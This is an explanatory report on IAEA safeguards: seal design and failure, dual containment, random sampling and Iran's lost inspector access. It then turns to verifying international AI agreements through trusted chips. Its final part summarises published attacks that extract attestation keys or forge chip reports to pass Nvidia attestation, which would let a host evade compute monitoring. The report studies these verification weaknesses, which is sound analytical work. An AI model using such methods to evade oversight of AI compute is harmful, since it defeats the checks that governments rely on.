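Limited funding may also slow the work. In 2025 the safeguards department had about 55,600 pieces of equipment and other assets on its register, which had cost over €259 million. It expected replacement costs from the late 2020s to exceed the funding it had usually received for them. The department listed better containment technology among its needs for 2026, but not among its 17 top priorities for outside support.

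### Sandia's Puck seal

Sandia's Puck shows how many problems can arise in turning a good idea into a usable seal. Its developers used the IAEA's 2020 requirements as a guide, although the agency had not ordered the seal and was designing the FVPS at the same time. They wanted inspectors to be able to see tampering at a glance.

*Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear plastic disc, 30 millimetres across, filled with chopped, multicoloured gel beads. The beads contain a chemical that permanently turns dark brown or black when oxygen reaches it. Breaking into the disc or pulling out the seal's wire lets in air. Each seal has a random arrangement of coloured pieces that identifies it and that a forger would have to reproduce.

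The wire made this difficult because it had to pass through an airtight body, and an inspector had to be able to insert it without letting in the air that would set off the alarm. The team used soft plugs that closed around the wire. It had first hoped to hold the wire in place with an adhesive, but decided that the adhesive would not withstand the 30-kilogram pull. It then designed small teeth that let the wire slide in only one direction.

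After many revisions the team assembled 83 seals for testing. One turned black soon after leaving the oxygen-free chamber where the team had built it, and four more changed colour when the team inserted their wires, an early failure rate of 6 percent. If inspectors used 15,000 such seals a year, the same rate would produce about 900 false alarms. Inspectors might notice many of these quickly enough to fit another seal, so the early failure rate was more a nuisance than a fatal flaw.

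The remaining seals went through tests based on what the IAEA had asked for:

| IAEA request | Puck result |
|---|---|
| Survive a fall of 1.2 m | No damage after falls of up to 3 m |
| Survive a person's weight | No damage under a load of up to 350 pounds (about 160 kg) |
| Withstand −50 to +150 °C for up to three years | Visible darkening within four days at 55 and 70 °C |

Ultraviolet light and radiation also caused the darkening, and at room temperature it developed over a few months. After three or four months, some seals were dark enough for an inspector to suspect tampering. The IAEA may leave a seal in place for three years, so a host that had not tampered with a seal could be accused of doing so because a plastic part had aged.

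At first the old seals still worked, turning fully black within two hours when the team broke into them. But seals that had touched a strong radiation source for 12 days were already black, and breaking into them made no visible difference. Such a seal would cause a false alarm and could not then show a real intrusion. Seals kept 15 to 20 centimetres from the source looked normal and still turned black when broken into.

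To find the cause, the team built 85 more seals in 17 versions, five of each. Every version with plugs aged significantly. Only those without plugs stayed fresh for more than four months, but they could not hold a wire. White and colleagues suspect that the rubbery plug material dries out, becomes porous and lets air in. In 2024 they were looking for another material. They had originally planned to have a finished and tested prototype by July 2023.

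All of these tests concerned manufacture and the environment. The team checked that an opened seal changed colour, but it reports no attempt by outside testers to defeat the seal. Even with perfect plugs, the Puck would have needed a vulnerability assessment, and fixing a weakness found there might have interfered with something that already worked.

### Retiring a design before anyone defeats it

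Because replacement takes so long, an agency that waits for proof of a defeat will act many years too late, and it may never get the proof. A successful defeat leaves nothing for the inspector to notice, so she would see the same long record without discovered defeats whether the seal was sound or a host had been defeating it for years.

White and colleagues similarly argue that leaving a seal on a container longer gives adversaries more time to plan an attack on it, and that keeping a design in service longer gives adversaries more time to exploit any weakness they have found. They therefore recommend replacing individual seals periodically and argue that seal technology should keep advancing because adversaries do.

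Suppose, for illustration, that each year a seal design is in use, there is a 3 percent chance that some host discovers a reliable way to defeat it. The chance that at least one host has done so is then about 26 percent after ten years and 78 percent after fifty. A host that finds a method can use it until the design leaves service. Retiring the design after ten years would limit both the chance of a discovery and how long a host could exploit it.

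This reasoning holds only if hosts are slow to discover weaknesses. The Los Alamos team often devised an attack within minutes. If a host can find a weakness that quickly, replacing the seal every ten years will hardly hinder it. Early retirement helps most when an attack requires slow work, such as obtaining samples, perfecting a repair or learning how the inspectors examine the seal. Defeating a metal cap seal well enough to pass examination at the laboratory in Vienna may well require such work.

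A new design also carries risks, because its weaknesses are less familiar and inspectors have yet to learn what ordinary wear looks like. The team noticed the Puck's ageing only because it watched the prototypes for months. An agency that changed its seals too often might replace a well-understood device with one whose faults it had not yet discovered, and would have to pay for the assessment each time.

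Planned replacement has a diplomatic advantage. If the IAEA changed its seals only after a defeat, every change would reveal that the old seal had failed. States would ask which containers that seal had protected and whether past conclusions about them were still valid. If the IAEA also replaces seals because they are old or expensive to check, it can remove a doubtful design without accusing anyone, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has found a weakness.

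## Layered measures, accepted risk and re-measurement in safeguards

The IAEA has to allow for a host that can defeat its current seals, no matter how often the agency replaces them, so it tries not to base a conclusion on a single seal. It also uses cameras and random measurements, and looks for signs of cheating elsewhere in the state. These extra layers protect well only if the host cannot get past several of them with one attack or one refusal.

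### Dual containment and surveillance

In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the IAEA distinguishes single from dual containment and surveillance. Planners first list the plausible ways of removing material from a site, which the agency calls diversion paths. A single system has at least one device covering each path, while a dual system has two, which must be "functionally independent" and "not subject to a common tampering or failure mode". The IAEA's examples are two different types of seal, or seals together with surveillance.

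The second condition guards against common-mode failure, in which one cause or attack disables several measures at once. Two metal cap seals on the same lid would not meet this condition, because a host that can defeat one can presumably defeat the other. The IAEA may still back up a device with a similar one, but it treats this as protection against breakdowns and does not call it a dual system.

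A seal and a camera come closer to meeting the condition. Richter explains that a camera must take pictures at intervals much shorter than the fastest possible removal would take, so that at least two images show the item moving and its direction. To defeat both, a host would have to restore the seal and keep its work out of the pictures.

Even so, both devices stand in the host's building, and the same few inspectors may review the results of both. Combining devices can also make one depend on another. Richter describes systems that record an image only if another sensor registers something, such as a certain level of radiation or the opening of an electronic seal. This spares inspectors from reviewing thousands of pictures of an empty room. But if the seal triggers the camera, a host that stops the seal from registering an opening may also stop the camera from recording it.

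The shorter entry in the IAEA's 2022 glossary still advises using dual measures where material is difficult to verify, but leaves out the requirement that the two devices be independent. Without that requirement, a second device may add very little. The glossary has no legal force, though, and the agency may well have kept the rule in its internal procedures.

### How much a second measure adds

Suppose a seal and a camera would each reveal a given theft 60 percent of the time. (These figures are invented, and the IAEA is not known to publish real ones.) If the devices are fully independent, the host has a 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, chance of escaping both, so together they detect the theft 84 percent of the time.

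If the two devices succeed or fail together in 30 percent of cases, the second device adds nothing in those cases, and the chance of detection stays at 60 percent. In the remaining 70 percent of cases it is 84 percent. The overall chance of detection is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.84 = 0.768, or 76.8 percent. The host's chance of escaping detection therefore rises from 16 to 23.2 percent, an increase of 45 percent.

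This calculation assumes that shared failures happen at random, but a host would look for them. If the host found one attack that disabled both devices, it would use that attack every time. The chance of detection could then fall close to zero, far below the 60 percent that one device provides against an ordinary attack.

A second device also causes more false alarms. The IAEA accepts the result of a dual system only if both devices worked as specified, the data from both confirm what the operator declared, and neither shows signs of tampering. If each device fails for reasons other than tampering in 1 percent of inspections, about 2 percent of dual results will need follow-up.

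### Five containers and one good attack

A host that has to open several containers also seems more likely to be caught. If each opening carries a 20 percent chance of detection, the host has a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of opening five containers undetected, so the inspectors have a 67 percent chance of catching it at least once.

However, this assumes that each opening has an independent chance of being detected, which is doubtful when the host uses the same attack on the same type of seal. The 20 percent may instead describe uncertainty about whether inspectors can detect the attack at all. Perhaps one attack in five leaves a mark that inspectors recognise, and the other four leave nothing they would notice. If the host has chosen one of those four, inspectors will miss every opening, so the overall chance of detection remains 20 percent whether the host opens five containers or fifty.

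Practice helps the host in a similar way. If it rehearses until inspectors would notice only 2 percent of its attempts, its risk of being detected when opening five containers is less than 10 percent, even if the attempts are independent.

Repeating an attack can also harm the host. If inspectors later learn what mark the attack leaves, they can look for it on every seal and photograph they have kept, and may discover all five openings at once. This is a good reason to keep old seals and images for many years, although keeping them won't help if the attack leaves no mark.

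### Measuring a random sample

Measuring the material does not depend on the seal, so it is a better second layer than another seal. The IAEA (2014) told its governing board that material accountancy, verified on site, would remain the primary basis for concluding that nobody had diverted declared material.

Inspectors can often measure the plutonium in a can without opening it. Some plutonium nuclei split spontaneously and release several neutrons together. An instrument around the can counts neutrons that arrive almost simultaneously, and the rate of these coincidences indicates how much plutonium is inside. A can full of sand might have an intact seal and the right weight, but it would not produce the right rate of coincidences.

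The inspectors do not need to measure every can. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA gives an approximate formula for the number they need:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of cans in the store, β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft, and d is the number of cans the host would have to empty to obtain the amount that concerns the inspectors. Imagine a store with 100 cans, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium. The host must empty four of them to obtain a significant quantity, so N is 100 and d is 4. The IAEA has used three levels of detection probability, which require the following samples:

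| Level | Intended chance of detection | Cans to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 6 |
| Medium | 50% | 16 |
| High | 90% | 44 |

These odds apply even if the host has defeated every seal in the store without leaving a trace. They require that the inspectors choose the cans at random, that the host cannot refill the empty ones before they are measured, and that the instrument can detect an empty can.

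The host might try to avoid the last problem by taking 80 grams from each of the 100 cans. Every can the inspectors picked would then be short, but only by 4 percent, and a quick measurement might miss such a small difference. The IAEA therefore divides its sample among several methods. Some are meant to find cans missing most of their contents, and others to find partial or slight shortfalls.

Repeated random sampling increases the chance of detection over time, which repeated seal checks may not do. Measuring six of the 100 cans gives about a 22 percent chance of finding at least one of the four empty cans. If the inspectors draw a new sample of six every month, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding one within a year. The host cannot improve its odds by practising, because the result depends on which cans the inspectors choose.

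Measurement is less effective in large plants that process liquids and powders. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure the total to within half a percent would have an uncertainty of 40 kilograms, or five significant quantities. A host could try to hide a theft within that uncertainty. Richter points out that detection becomes less likely as the amount of material grows, and concludes that seals, cameras and inspections matter more in such plants. Inspectors there have to rely more on devices whose chance of failure they cannot calculate.

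### Short-notice and unannounced inspections

A host that knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it, for instance by borrowing material from another plant to fill its empty cans while the inspectors are there. The IAEA lists such borrowing among the ways of concealing a diversion, along with dummy items, false records and tampering with seals or cameras.

Inspectors can make borrowing much harder by arriving unannounced or at short notice. Some operators also submit "mailbox" declarations, which are time-stamped electronic records of their work that they cannot later withdraw. The inspectors then arrive at a random time and check whether the plant matches the latest record. An operator planning to deceive them would have to keep its false story consistent every day.

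In 2014 the IAEA reported that it made short-notice inspections at 46 facilities in 13 states, and had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 states. At the end of 2013 it also had 278 camera and radiation systems sending data from 123 facilities to its offices. Before introducing such methods, the IAEA discusses with the state or operator whether they can meet the practical conditions, so the host has some influence over how unexpected an inspection can be.

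### Looking at the whole state

In the 1990s the IAEA learned that some states had undeclared nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Seals in declared stores could not have revealed these. The agency responded by looking beyond individual facilities to evaluate each state's nuclear activities as a whole.

The IAEA uses acquisition path analysis to work out every technically plausible way a state could obtain material for a weapon. The analysis does not consider whether the state wants to. In one of the IAEA's examples, a state takes declared uranium from a conversion plant and secretly makes it into targets. It then irradiates the targets in a declared research reactor and secretly separates the resulting plutonium. The agency tries to detect each step, if possible with more than one measure.

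A host that defeated a seal at the conversion plant would have completed only the first of the four steps. If inspectors had a 20 percent chance of detecting each step, independently of the others, they would have a 59 percent chance of detecting at least one. Independence is more plausible here than for five identical seals, because the steps take place at different sites and leave different evidence. Inspectors might notice missing uranium at one site and traces of plutonium on a wall at another. But the same government controls access to all the sites and could close them all at once.

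If a state gives the IAEA wider access and the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity anywhere in the state, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. By 2014 the IAEA had adapted its safeguards for 53 states on this basis and could check some of their facilities less intensively. Evaluating the whole state therefore partly replaces other checks. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but a mistaken conclusion about a state would also weaken the inspections that might have corrected it.

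### Detection goals and accepted risk

The IAEA traditionally sets goals for how much missing material it wants to detect, how quickly, and with what probability, rather than expressing acceptable risk as a single number for each state or seal. Planners accept a one in ten chance of missing the theft of a significant quantity when the detection probability is set at the high level of 90 percent, and a four in five chance when it is set at the low level of 20 percent. The chosen probability depends on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection, and the agency has generally assigned higher probabilities to material that a state could use directly in a weapon.

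The goals for timing depend on how much work the material would still need:

| Material | Example | Time within which the IAEA aims to detect a sudden diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use, unirradiated | Separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium | 1 month |
| Direct use, irradiated | Plutonium in spent fuel | 3 months |
| Indirect use | Natural or low-enriched uranium | 1 year |

The IAEA may allow more time in states for which it has drawn the broader conclusion. Even one month leaves some risk, because a well-prepared state could convert pure plutonium oxide faster than that.

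The agency also accepts a greater risk of missing smaller thefts. If inspectors measure 44 of the 100 cans, a host that has emptied four has about a 9 percent chance of escaping detection, while one that has emptied only two has a 31 percent chance. Emptying two cans in each of two similar stores would not help the host much, because it would have to escape detection at both, and its chance of doing so would be a little under 10 percent.

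The percentages describe only the part of the system that relies on measurement. Richter notes that nobody can determine a detection probability for a facility where inspectors make no quantitative measurements. For a sealed store of spent fuel, the IAEA can list the devices it used and their results, but it cannot calculate the chance that a host got past them. The Los Alamos tests do not provide that probability either, because they rarely included blind trials with real inspectors. The IAEA is therefore least able to quantify the residual risk that comes from seals.

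Whether a 20 percent chance of detection is enough also depends on what the host government stands to lose. It may deter a government that expects severe sanctions, but even a 50 percent chance may not deter one that expects months of argument followed by a compromise.

### When a seal gives no clear answer

The IAEA's 2001 glossary classifies the results of containment and surveillance as acceptable, not acceptable or inconclusive. A result is acceptable if the devices worked, their data support the operator's declarations and there is no sign of tampering. A broken seal or a lighting failure can make a result not acceptable. A result may be inconclusive because of normal work that the operator declared in advance, such as moving a large piece of equipment in front of a camera.

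An inconclusive result can leave a gap in the inspectors' knowledge, but it is not an accusation. When a result is not acceptable, inspectors take the follow-up steps the IAEA has set for that type of facility. They can ask the operator for an explanation and compare it with the records and with other devices. If doubt remains, they measure the material again. If the new measurement agrees with the declared figure, they have a new starting point and do not need to find out what happened to the seal. If they cannot measure immediately, they can "freeze" the material under new seals, which stop the gap from growing but do not restore the lost knowledge.

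### Spent fuel that inspectors cannot easily measure again

Spent fuel is still fairly easy to check while it is in a cooling pool. It gives off a blue glow, and inspectors can use a viewing device from above to distinguish it from dummy objects. A more elaborate instrument can detect whether someone has removed a single fuel pin, one of the many thin rods in an assembly.

Checking becomes much harder once the operator loads the fuel into a thick-walled cask. Richter notes that operators will keep such casks for a long time and do not intend to open them for regular stocktaking. Even looking at the bottom of a cask may require lifting it. Inspectors can avoid lifting it by using a seal to attach the cask to something immovable, so that an intact seal also shows nobody has moved it.

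The IAEA tries to complete its checks before the cask or canister is closed for good, because it cannot measure the contents afterward. It describes a system that compares the operator's declarations with data from safeguards instruments almost as the work happens. The system can notify the operator when the two agree, and the operator may then take an irreversible step such as welding the canister shut.

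After that, the agency normally relies on dual containment and surveillance, partly to avoid measuring the fuel again. The rule against common-mode failure is most important here because a host that defeated both measures on a cask might never face a later random measurement. If a host defeated one seal on an accessible can, such a measurement might reveal the theft.

If both devices failed visibly, the inspectors' choices would also be poor. They could ask the operator to open the cask in a shielded facility, which would be expensive and expose workers to some radiation. They could measure from outside, through the thick walls, and accept more uncertainty. Or they could rely on records and the rest of the state's behaviour.

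The difficulty of handling spent fuel also protects it. A host would need heavy equipment to move the fuel and a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, which would give the IAEA other chances to discover the theft. Relying on seals is therefore more reasonable for a cask of spent fuel than for a small can of separated plutonium. This argument is weaker if the state already has a reprocessing plant or the IAEA has little access outside the store.

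### Iran's loss of continuity, 2021 to 2026

In Iran, inspectors lost access to much of the nuclear programme, and several layers of safeguards stopped working at the same time. The IAEA knew that it had lost access and told its member states, so this was not a covert seal defeat.

According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the first large loss came in February 2021. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and places, and stopped providing early design information about new facilities. Since then, inspectors have had no access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. They continued to check declared nuclear material.

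On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and activities, and said the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but in November Iran declared that agreement terminated.

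Further American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 again halted the agency's work in Iran. In early June, inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant. For all the other declared facilities, the IAEA reported that it had received neither information nor access in the period since its previous report. It could no longer answer several basic questions:

| Subject | Access lost | What the IAEA could not establish |
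|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | February 2021 | How many Iran has, and whether it is still making them |
| Undeclared material and activities | February 2021 | Whether any exist |
| Enriched uranium | June 2025 | How much remains, in what form, and where |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Never inspected | Its exact location and status, and whether it holds nuclear material |

The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. At 60 percent, the estimated total would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency's goal for such material is to detect a diversion within a month. By mid-November 2026, it had been unable to check this stock for 17 months.

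Satellite images gave the IAEA some information that Iran could not withhold. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The images were a reason to ask for an inspection, but they could not show what the vehicles carried or how much uranium was in the tunnels.

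The situation had barely improved by late 2026. According to a confidential IAEA report of 13 November, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

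Iran's ambassador argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, the state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran also told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack but remained committed to resuming safeguards when conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

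### What recovery in Iran would need

The IAEA told Iran in January 2026 that it needed declarations, reports on the damaged facilities and their material, and access to check them. Without these, it could not conclude that nobody had diverted declared material. Inspectors would also have to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant and visit it. The agency could give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material only if Iran applied the Additional Protocol again.

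For the enriched uranium, recovery would mostly mean finding and measuring it. Any seals that inspectors left in June 2025 may still be intact, but they are useful only when someone can inspect them. Inspectors would be wise to measure the material even if the seals looked perfect, since the host would have had many months of unsupervised access to them and bombing could have damaged the containers.

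If the inspectors found close to 440.9 kilograms, they could be fairly confident about that stock again. If they found 350, they would still have to decide whether the missing 91 kilograms lay under rubble, had leaked away or had gone to a secret site, because the measurement would not show the cause of the shortage.

The gap for centrifuges is harder to close. Inspectors could count the machines Iran showed them, but they have no recent verified total to compare with that count. They would have to reconstruct more than five years of production from records, purchases and interviews, and Iran could falsify or withhold much of this evidence. Re-measurement can establish what a host has in a known place today, but it cannot easily detect items made since the last verification and stored elsewhere.

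Iran's case also shows a limit of the earlier arithmetic. Random measurements, seals, cameras and unannounced visits may fail independently when a host tries to deceive inspectors inside a plant, but they all fail together if the inspectors cannot enter it. Lost access is at least visible, so governments know they have a problem even if they cannot agree on a response. The IAEA lists refusal of access as a possible anomaly, alongside signs of tampering with seals.

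### The public record of covert defeats

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a state covertly defeating an IAEA seal. States have removed seals openly, as North Korea did in December 2002 before it expelled the inspectors. The IAEA also lists seal tampering among concealment methods and possible anomalies, but these lists describe what the agency prepares for and are not evidence that a state has done it.

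The less likely a defeat is to become public, the less the lack of a known case proves. Suppose that states had secretly defeated seals ten times. If each defeat had a 20 percent chance of coming to light, through an inspection, a defector or a change of government, the chance that all ten had stayed secret would be 11 percent. If each had a 2 percent chance of coming to light, the chance that all ten had stayed secret would be 82 percent. Nobody knows which chance of exposure is closer to the truth. Even a defeat that inspectors discovered might not become public, because the agency treats much of its inspection data as confidential and could settle the matter privately with the state.

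The record is also consistent with hosts having had little reason to try to tamper with seals. A state that can build a secret facility may prefer doing so to stealing material that inspectors have already counted, and the undeclared activities discovered in the 1990s fit that pattern. Seals may have helped push states toward secret sites, or states may have preferred those sites for other reasons.

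The lack of a known case is therefore some evidence against frequent, careless defeats, but very weak evidence that a capable host could not defeat a seal. The Los Alamos tests are much better evidence of whether a host could, although they cannot show whether any state has tried. It would be a mistake for the IAEA to cut back on random measurements because it had never caught a host defeating a seal, since those measurements are among the few ways it could catch one.

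## AI verification plans that rely on trusted chips, and how such chips have been broken, 2023 to 2026

The IAEA has used seals for six decades, and the public record contains almost no cases of hosts defeating them. No international agreement is publicly known to rely on reports from AI chips yet, but researchers have already published several ways to falsify such reports. Negotiators can therefore study some of the failures before a treaty depends on the chips.

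### What an AI agreement might need to check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect two kinds of violation: training runs that break agreed rules, for example by exceeding a limit on computation, and data centres that are secret or larger than permitted. Five of the methods, including satellite images and tips from whistleblowers, need no permission from the suspected state. Three need inspectors at data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two depend on the chips themselves, which would report their location and any prohibited use.

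Trusted chips attract so much interest because monitoring from outside the chip reveals little about what a computer is calculating. A power meter can show that a data center is running at full load, but not whether it is training an AI model or running a climate simulation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

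Proposed limits usually apply to the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a round figure chosen for illustration, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. To tell whether a host had crossed the limit, inspectors would need to know how many chips worked together, for how long and on what.

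A host could also split one large training run into many smaller ones. Ansari cites a calculation for BLOOM, a language model trained with 5.8 × 10²³ operations. In theory, its developers could have presented the training as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations each. The verifier, the body that checks the reports, would have to add up the reports from many chips without missing any or counting any twice.

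### The evidence chips could supply

To check a chip's location, servers at known places would send it a challenge and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometres. Cables and processing add delay, so the true distance is usually much shorter, and replies to several servers narrow the area further. A host can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

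However, the timing of a reply locates the secret key that signs it, and the key may not be where the chip is. A host that copied the key to a small computer near one of the servers could move the AI chip anywhere, which is equivalent to removing a tag from the item it identifies. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* proposes identifying individual chips by small differences in their timing, much as the IAEA identifies a metal cap seal by its random scratches.

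Checking the size of a training run requires other evidence. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between chips, which would help a verifier determine how many chips worked together. Counters on each chip could measure the amount of computation. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but its designers meant them for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

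Another design would scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use about half a percent of an H100's transistors. Ansari doubts that such small circuits would have room for protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its power supply.

Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes concentrating the protection in one place, with a separate "guarantee processor" on the path that data takes in and out of the AI chip. This processor would sign statements about the chip's work, such as how much computation a training run used or whether a model passed a safety test, without revealing the model. An enclosure around the system would erase the secrets inside and disable the chip if it sensed an intrusion.

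The enclosure would work much like an anti-evidence seal and, like one, would depend on its sensors detecting every intrusion. A false alarm would cost far more than with the Los Alamos team's $8 Time Trap, because it would ruin an expensive AI chip. If one enclosure in a thousand triggered by mistake each year (an invented rate), a host with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them a year, and inspectors would have to decide whether each loss was an accident.

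### One chip's report on its way to the verifier

Today's commercial chips offer a simpler kind of evidence. Suppose that a treaty body wants to know whether an Nvidia chip in a host's data centre is working under approved software. The server also contains an ordinary central processor from Intel. Part of that processor's work takes place in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the two processors' reports fit together. In the treaty example, the exchange would go roughly as follows:

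1. The verifier sends the server a new random number.
2. The Nvidia chip measures its own firmware and settings, adds the number and signs the result with its attestation key.
3. The Intel processor measures the software in its protected area and signs a second report.
4. The host's network carries both reports to the verifier. The host can block them, but any alteration should invalidate the signatures.
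5. The verifier traces one signature back to Nvidia and the other to Intel, checks the random number and compares the measurements with the approved values.
6. If everything agrees, the Nvidia chip releases the keys for the encrypted work, and the AI software can start.

The verifier therefore depends on two manufacturers and two sets of secret keys. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who compromises the protected software on the central processor also undermines the protection of the Nvidia chip, because that software controls the chip's setup.

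Even a genuine pair of reports would not show how large a training run was. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's equivalent system, explains that attestation establishes which code the machine loaded, not whether that code is correct. To enforce a limit on computation, the approved software would have to count operations, and someone would have to check that it did so correctly. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a way to attest to properties of large generative models with Intel processors and H100s, but its threat model excludes physical attacks, including swapping AI chips.

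### What AI researchers took from nuclear verification

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concluded that, with certain preparations, verifying compliance with rules on large-scale AI training would be no harder than problems states had already managed in nuclear arms control. The preparations included developing a secure, affordable way to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets.

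Baker suggests three layers of defence for detecting tampering at declared sites. Inspectors would examine chips chosen at random by identity number. Cameras would watch data centres, stores and shipments. Human sources, such as employees giving interviews or tips, would provide information that inspectors and cameras could not.

He also estimated the work involved. He assumed a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, far more than existed, in which a serious violation would need between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would then have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one used in the violation. The number they must examine depends mainly on the proportion of altered chips. If a host had altered 10,000 of one million chips, a random sample of about 230 would give the same chance.

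These figures depend on inspectors being able to recognise an altered chip. Inspectors can compare a seal with a photograph from the day they fitted it, but Baker does not say what they would look for on a chip. If the host had copied a chip's key without leaving a mark, even examining every chip would not reveal it. Baker's confidence also rests partly on the absence of known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but that record, like the one for seals, leaves out any failures that nobody detected.

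Wasil and colleagues call the IAEA's seals the most significant precedent for detailed inspection of hardware. They describe what the seals are designed to do, but not how the seals performed in tests. They are more cautious about the chips, and list possible evasions such as altered firmware, falsified activity logs and false locations. They suggest combining methods so that one covers another's gaps.

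Ansari's reasoning is the closest to the thinking behind seals. He argues that governance chips don't need to be tamper-proof, as long as a state that attacks its own chips leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. He accepts that a state's laboratories could open and probe individual chips, but thinks it economically implausible that they would do so to thousands. He worries more about a state planting a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then carry it.

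In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. The three she discusses at length are all ways to gather information. She rates a shared database of public sources as highly feasible and voluntary reporting by AI companies as moderately feasible. She rates compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre as having low feasibility, because no international body has the power to demand them. None of the three needs a chip that can resist tampering by its owner. Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's success to the way it compares what states declare with what inspectors measure and what outsiders report.

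### What exists and what is still a design

Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms in April 2026. The ratings are his own reading of published work, and secret projects may be further ahead. The table combines some of his findings with later information about Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

| Evidence | State in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection of data centres | Possible now | Labour, and no continuous coverage |
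| Signed reports from commercial chips | Sold to cloud customers | Protection from a host that has the machine |
| Encrypted links between AI chips in one system | Available on Nvidia's Blackwell generation | Evidence covering a whole training cluster |
| Location from reply times | Feasible soon in software | Hardware that strongly resists tampering |
| International chip registry | Feasible soon | Identities that are hard to copy |
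| Secure counting of operations on the chip | Design only | A working prototype |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Design only | A prototype that has survived physical attacks |
| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Concept only | A way to manage the keys and settle disputes |

The mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If companies had started in April 2026, enough chips would be in use between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari thinks the chance to require such mechanisms could disappear as early as about 2032, as chip manufacturing spreads to more countries and developers learn to train models across scattered sites.

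Ammann and Dalrymple propose a quicker first step, a three-year programme with a budget of about $30 million, which they believe could produce a mature prototype for industry to develop further. This figure does not include the cost of redesigning commercial chips or replacing old ones. Wasil and colleagues note that many advanced chips already in circulation lack such mechanisms, so an agreement would need another way to deal with them.

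### Published breaks of attestation

Until new designs arrive, any verifier that wanted signed reports would have to use something like today's commercial products. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that with these products, a cloud company runs the chip, its manufacturer secures it, and a customer controls the data. The customer doesn't have to trust the cloud company's software or administrators, but still has to trust whoever physically holds the machine, which under a treaty would be the host. *AMD SEV-SNP* states that the security model relies on whoever holds the machine to refrain from invasive attacks on the hardware.

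Ansari describes repeated failures of SGX, an older Intel system, as a warning about how hard protected areas are to secure. Research published since 2025 has extended the problem to modern servers:

- Two attacks called WireTap and Battering RAM defeated SGX's protection of data on Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors; both needed physical access, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope.
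- Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe extracting attestation keys from newer Intel servers that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted; the attack needed physical access, and Intel kept to the same position.
- The same team extracted signing keys from a protected area on a recent AMD server processor, again with physical access, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope.
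- With its forged Intel reports, the team also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI work without any protection, which required physical access to an Intel server.
- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's Milan server processors by software alone, without physical access.

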